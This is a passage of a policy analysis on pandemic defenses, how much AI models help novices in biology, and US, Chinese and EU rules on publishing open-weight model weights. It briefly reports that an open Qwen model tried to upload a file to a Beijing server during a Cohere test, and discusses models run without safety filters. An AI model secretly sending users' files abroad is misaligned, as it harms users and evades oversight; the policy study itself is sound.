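If screening fails, the next defense is to detect the disease early. Health agencies can test sewage, air travelers and hospital patients. Most such tests look for known pathogens, but a laboratory can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample and search for something unfamiliar. If infections double every five days, an outbreak found 30 days sooner is 64 times smaller. Doctors noticed Covid-19 within weeks because it soon put people in hospital, whereas HIV spread for decades before they recognized AIDS in 1981. Routine sequencing would help most with diseases that stay hidden for a long time.

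An agency that already collects samples might add this kind of sequencing within months, but a country without the laboratories would probably need years. Monitoring is patchy even in rich countries, and it protects people only if officials act on an ambiguous result, perhaps before anyone has died.

A well-fitted respirator filters out airborne particles whatever virus they carry, so it can protect people from pathogens nobody has identified. Early in 2020, US officials estimated that the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a severe pandemic, and manufacturers took much of that year to expand production. Reusable respirators would be better to stockpile than disposable masks because they last for years and need only new filters. A government that began buying them now might equip its essential workers in a year or two. However, stockpiles tend to lose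 their funding between emergencies, and the government would still have to distribute the respirators and make sure they fit.

Buildings can provide similar protection without people having to do anything. Ventilation and filters remove airborne particles, and ultraviolet lamps can inactivate viruses. Tripling the supply of clean air to a well-mixed room cuts the concentration of airborne virus by up to two-thirds, although it does much less for someone standing next to an infected person. In 2023, ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols, but it binds building owners only where a government or contract requires it. Portable filters can be in place within weeks, but refitting most schools, offices and hospitals would take many years.

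### How much models help beginners

These delays matter for open-weight models only if the models make an attack more likely. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment so far, a randomized trial. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. All the participants could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

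The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't measure the difference precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. A trial would need around 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

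Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. This is weaker evidence than the main result because they chose the analysis after seeing the data. But people with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that a large effect is unlikely and a modest one possible.

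That conclusion holds for models from mid-2025. Whether it applies to newer ones depends on why the participants failed. If they failed only because they lacked hands-on laboratory skill, better written advice would help them only a little. But the models also made mistakes, often suggesting the wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research institute RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. They took this as a sign that lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier. Newer models that make fewer such mistakes could therefore help beginners more than the trial suggests.

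The trial also provides little evidence about other kinds of attacker. Its participants worked alone for eight weeks. A trained biologist might ask better questions and notice wrong answers, and a funded team could keep trying for a year.

Computer-based tests give far more alarming results. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post by one of the trial's authors (2026). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those tasks required answers on a screen, and Hong and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that novices would have the same advantage in a laboratory.

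Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The newer laboratory results come from expert teams. In a study published in August 2026 and described by Hindustan Times, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Separately, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein from $698 to $422 a gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. These projects show that AI can contribute to practical biology when skilled people and good equipment are available. Neither produced anything dangerous or compared people with and without AI, so they can't show how much a model would help an attacker.

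### What open-weight models can do in biology

The public evidence on open-weight models is even more limited. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could also serve harmful purposes. The article gives no scores, and the gap on test questions may differ from the gap in laboratory work.

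Even so, the finding makes it hard to take comfort from the 2025 trial. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so a model a few months behind it is probably more capable than the ones Hong and colleagues tested. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, also suggests this, though it concerned overall ability. The participants in the trial used models without their usual filters, and anyone can run GLM-5.2 that way. A group could repeat the experiment with a stronger model by downloading one for free. Filtering the training data of future models would not change that, and no company could monitor the group's work as Anthropic monitors the use of Claude.

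### Why four months changes little

Suppose again that evaluators take a month to confirm a danger, so that the warning time is 3 months with a four-month lag and minus 1 month with none. The 29 months below are the time the US screening policy is taking, and the other response times are assumptions:

| Defense | Response time | With a four-month lag | With no lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for a flaw in screening software | 2 months | 1 month early | 3 months late |
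| Screening rule for federally funded buyers | 29 months | 26 months late | 30 months late |
| Respirators for essential workers | 24 months | 21 months late | 25 months late |
| Cleaner air in most public buildings | 10 years | 117 months late | 121 months late |

Without the lag, the software fix would arrive late instead of early. The screening rule would be late with or without the lag, but losing the lag lengthens the exposure by about 15%. If an attack were equally likely in every month, the expected harm over that period would also rise by about 15%, which matters when the harm could be a pandemic. Keeping the lag would prevent only that increase. For the rule to be ready on time, the lag would have to be 30 months, and no recent measurement of open-weight models is close to that.

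Developers of closed models were adding safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. If SaferAI and CAISI are right about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model had probably already caught up with those models by June 2026, 16 months before the US screening policy takes full effect. Another warning based on a closed model would not have brought the policy forward unless officials had acted on it much faster.

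The slow defenses therefore have to start without waiting for an evaluation to trigger them. Several would be useful anyway. 王 reports that Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic, and cleaner air would reduce ordinary winter infections. Other work would cost little to start but lacks people to do it. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop synthesizers necessary for their 2030 goals, but as far as they can tell, no one works on the problem full-time.

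## Whether rival countries would both hold weights back

Anyone in the world can download a model published in one country, so withholding weights can protect people until slow defenses are finished only if developers everywhere do it. The leading American developers already keep their best models closed, so the outcome depends mainly on China, whose developers publish the best open-weight models. Without those models, open-weight models would trail closed ones by about six months.

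### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) lists 23 AI technologies among them. China would ban the export of 6 of these and require a license for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

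China's AI export bans are fairly narrow. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), they include AI systems that generate malicious code, hide it from detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems. AI tools that help find software flaws would need a license if they met certain benchmarks.

The entry that matters most for open-weight models covers the core technology of large models, including weights and source code. A model would need a license if it met any one of three criteria. ChinaTalk (2026) worked out which Chinese models meet them. Two newer models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max, also exceed the limit on size:

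| Criterion | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP in training | None by October 20, 2026. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Several, including Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen4-Max |
| A place in the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking |

The draft rule's criteria of parameter count, training compute and top-ten rankings don't measure how dangerous a model is. GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considered comparable to Mythos Preview, has 753 billion parameters and probably used less than a tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP, so only the ranking criterion could cover it. The draft doesn't name a ranking body. A top-ten place for overall performance, training efficiency or usage would count, so the rule could also cover a weak but popular model. A developer could avoid the parameter limit by building a slightly smaller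 model.

### What the draft would stop

The draft treats a covered model differently depending on how it leaves China. 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the commerce ministry's explanation:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through a website, an app or an interface for other software | Outside the controls |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, but may qualify for an automatic license |
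| Gives the weights to a foreign company to run itself | An export that needs a license |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Automatic license, cleared almost as soon as the developer files |
| Has already published the weights | Outside the controls |

A developer would therefore face more scrutiny for giving weights to one foreign bank than for releasing them publicly. The draft could slow private deals and limit what foreign cloud companies get, but as written it would rarely stop an open release.

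Officials could still make automatic licensing stricter than it sounds. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville, an analyst of Chinese AI, told the South China Morning Post it was unclear what the promised quick clearance would mean in practice. Even if licensing were a formality, the ministry would learn what a company was about to publish, and a later rule could turn the formality into a real review. Akin also describes automatic licensing as available only for the restricted entries. If regulators decided that a model fell under the ban on malicious-code technology, its developer presumably couldn't publish it legally. But the exemption for technology already in the public domain covers the banned entries too, so the controls wouldn't restrict copies of a model that had already been released.

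The draft may even speed up releases in the short term. ChinaTalk points out that the public-domain exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue is in force, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. They must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for foreign use, let a foreign owner take control of it, or do anything else the ministry later specifies. This list doesn't explicitly mention publishing weights, but ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing. Registration informs the ministry but doesn't require its approval. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has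 2.8 trillion parameters, on November 4, almost three weeks after the requirement took effect.

The public consultation ended on November 15. Soon afterwards, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued in Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* that the draft was routine regulation and left most AI technology free to export. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal, so seven weeks after the announcement, the registration duty was the only part in force.

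### Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek

Several Chinese developers changed their releases without waiting for the final rules. In November, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that China's top developers were reducing the offensive cyber abilities of their new models.

Alibaba went furthest, launching its flagship Qwen4-Max on November 16 without publishing the weights. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company also removed training data meant to improve attack skills, kept data on finding and fixing flaws, and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But Alibaba promised smaller versions of the series soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. If those are open-weight and good at hacking, keeping the largest model closed will achieve much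 less.

Tencent reduced its model's abilities without withholding it. For Hy4, released on November 4, it filtered out training material on writing exploits, taking software apart to study it, and penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission). The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* quotes the company recognizing the "potential safety risks" of advanced cyber and biological abilities. Tencent (2026) said it planned to publish the weights within days. Moonshot's results with similar filtering are a reason not to expect too much from Tencent's.

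DeepSeek, whose model CrowdStrike found in the VAPOR PANDA attacks, has gone further on paper. In early December, it posted a risk policy on its website covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) describes the policy as setting up three lines of defense, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that it restricts some future open releases. When a model is at or beyond the frontier in one of these risk areas, DeepSeek may stop open release unless its analysis finds a margin of safety and the company documents this internally, according to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

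This rule would cover a model that only matches the best closed one, unlike Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier. However, DeepSeek "may" stop the release but isn't required to, and it decides for itself whether the margin is large enough. The rule also seems to leave out a model that trails the frontier by a few months but is already dangerous. DeepSeek hasn't yet announced withholding a model because of this policy.

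These practices are new to the industry. The same article cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. Only 3.6% of them, or about 31, had published safety test results.

### Safety, state control or commerce

The filtering is the best evidence that Chinese developers take safety seriously, because it costs money, can weaken a model at legitimate security work, and attracts few customers. The draft is unlikely to have been the original reason for the filtering, since Hy4 came out only 19 days after it and Tencent had probably chosen the training data before the draft appeared.

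The state had already warned the companies, though. In July, Chinese authorities discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company could filter its data because it feared attacks, or because it feared its own government would blame it for them. Both motives lead to the same model today, but the second would disappear if the government lost interest.

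China's government has sent mixed signals. The Wire China reports that in July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In November, eight ministries published a plan for trade in services that promotes selling AI services abroad while preventing technology from leaking out, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》服務貿易發展「十五五」規劃發布*. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets. A state with that view might withhold even harmless weights, and it might keep a dangerous model for its own hackers.

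Commerce is the simplest explanation for Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max. The company charges $4.50 per million output tokens for the model, and nobody else can sell the same model for less if only Alibaba has the weights. Alibaba had also kept other top models closed, such as Qwen3-Max in 2025, long before the draft. At 2.4 trillion parameters, Qwen4-Max would be subject to the proposed license, but Moonshot had published a larger model 12 days earlier, so the draft can't have forced Alibaba to keep Qwen4-Max closed.

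The three motives currently favor the same decision about the very best models. They would conflict if a developer had a harmless model that the state wanted to keep, or a dangerous one that would win customers if it were free. A developer that falls behind has a particularly strong reason to publish its weights. ChinaTalk credits openness with winning Chinese companies trust and users around the world, though it reduced their revenue.

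### American and European rules

The US has no federal rule that would stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Framework would have put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, but it exempted published weights, as the Chinese draft does. California's SB 53, which uses the same threshold, requires developers to disclose their safety practices but doesn't forbid open release.

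Federal officials have paid more attention to Chinese models. In July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, some considered barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios reported that the administration also weighed sanctions on laboratories it accused of distilling American models. The government's voluntary framework for testing frontier models reportedly left out open-weight ones. The White House reportedly planned to include them once they matched Mythos, and Anthropic says they now do.

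On November 16, the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies that will sell complete packages of American AI abroad, from chips to applications, and tightened its chip rules, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. Neither measure limits what Americans may publish. Promoting American AI abroad could even give Chinese developers more reason to compete by releasing weights for free.

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of some open-weight models. It normally exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not if the models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. The developer must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep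 the model secure. A Chinese company that offers such a model in the EU has the same duties.

The largest Chinese models exceed the EU AI Act's threshold. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, and it can order a company to withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would come too late for weights already published. The Act does not ban publishing the weights of models above the threshold, but it gives a developer with European customers a reason to test first.

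EU rules may already have had some effect in China. DeepSeek's policy is about "systemic risk", and its four categories are nearly the same as those in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. DeepSeek may have written the policy partly to satisfy European regulators, although it says it drew on expert judgment and the international debate.

### Why a ban on using foreign models misses attackers

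Suppose the US forbids American companies to use GLM-5.3. A US bank would delete its copy, and American cloud companies would stop offering the model. A ransomware group in another country and a Chinese state-linked group like VAPOR PANDA would keep their copies. Both groups could still use the model to attack the bank, but the bank's security team could no longer use it to study attacks, the way Hugging Face used GLM-5.2.

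A ban would help against a different danger, such as a model that secretly sends its users' files abroad. According to Stan, the Canadian AI company Cohere said in October that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Keeping that model out of the bank would protect the bank from it, whatever anyone else did with the model.

Sanctions on a developer could affect only its future releases, by cutting its income or its access to chips. They could also backfire, since a company with no American business left to lose has less reason to respect American concerns.

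### Reasons to cooperate and reasons to defect

Both governments have reason to fear non-state attackers. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that the Chinese commerce ministry justified its draft by citing the danger that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could get AI attack tools and threaten humanity's common security. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, argues that the US and China share this interest despite their rivalry. He warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restricted model in either country. If only one country holds weights back, attackers can use the other's models.

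An invented example shows why shared fear may not be enough. Suppose a country gains 10 from publishing a dangerous model, through customers and influence, and that each country loses 30 once either of them has published one. The results for one country are:

| | The other country withholds | The other country publishes |
|---|---|---|
| This country withholds | 0 | −30 |
| This country publishes | −20 | −20 |

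A country does better by withholding weights if its rival also withholds them. If the rival publishes, the harm happens anyway, so the country does better to publish too and get the gain. Withholding is the better choice only if the chance that the rival withholds is above 10/30, or one-third.

That condition is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because companies make these decisions and one release is enough to cause the harm. If five other developers each have an independent 80% chance of withholding their weights, the chance that all five do so is only 33%, slightly less than the example requires. A government that thinks it would gain more from publishing than it would lose from the attacks will publish whatever the others do.

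Withholding weights has an advantage over other kinds of arms control in that a government gives up little military power, since its own agencies can still use them. Other countries can also easily tell if the weights have been openly released, because an open release is public by definition. They can't tell whether a developer has quietly passed the weights to someone, and an open release can't be reversed once they see it, so detection can only deter future releases.

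The two governments had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if criminals attacked one country and made it look like the work of the other. It could also carry warnings about a model that is about to come out, but it doesn't commit either country to withhold anything.

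Chan also suggests common safety guidelines for models and sharing information about people who try to misuse them. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the scholars' talks that led to the collection, replies to him in the same volume. Qi thinks cooperation is feasible if it starts small, focuses on specific dangerous uses and leaves room for economic development, and he opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion". A restriction on weights fits poorly with his position because it removes a model's harmless uses as well as its dangerous ones. It would be easier to defend if it covered only models that fail a specific test, such as one on biological weapons.

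### What would count as lasting restraint

A developer gives up little by withholding the weights of a model it can sell as a service, so doing this is weak evidence of restraint. Stronger evidence would be a Chinese developer cancelling a planned open-weight release because of a test result, and keeping to that decision after a competitor released a similar model. DeepSeek's next frontier model may be the first real test of its policy. The restraint would have to cover smaller models too.

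The best evidence that the Chinese government would hold weights back because they are dangerous would be a final catalogue that sets conditions for publishing such weights, followed by at least one refusal. A rule that only restricts sales to foreigners would be evidence of industrial policy. The best evidence from the US would be a testing requirement for open-weight models that covered American companies as well as Chinese ones. If both countries used the same threshold and let outsiders check the tests, each would have less reason to suspect the other of holding back only models it didn't want to publish anyway.

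Outsiders can compare China's best closed models with its best open ones. If closed Chinese models kept improving on hacking tests while the open ones stayed below a fixed level for a year or more, developers would probably be holding weights back. If both stopped improving at the same time, a chip shortage would be a more likely explanation. The evidence so far covers only a few months.

Even a formal rule might not last. In November 2026, China extended its suspension of export controls on gallium, germanium and other minerals going to the US until January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). Those controls fall under a separate legal regime, but the suspension shows that Beijing will temporarily lift an export restriction. China can restrict gallium exports again when the suspension ends, but if it lifted a restriction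 on weights for the same two months, any model published in that time would stay available.
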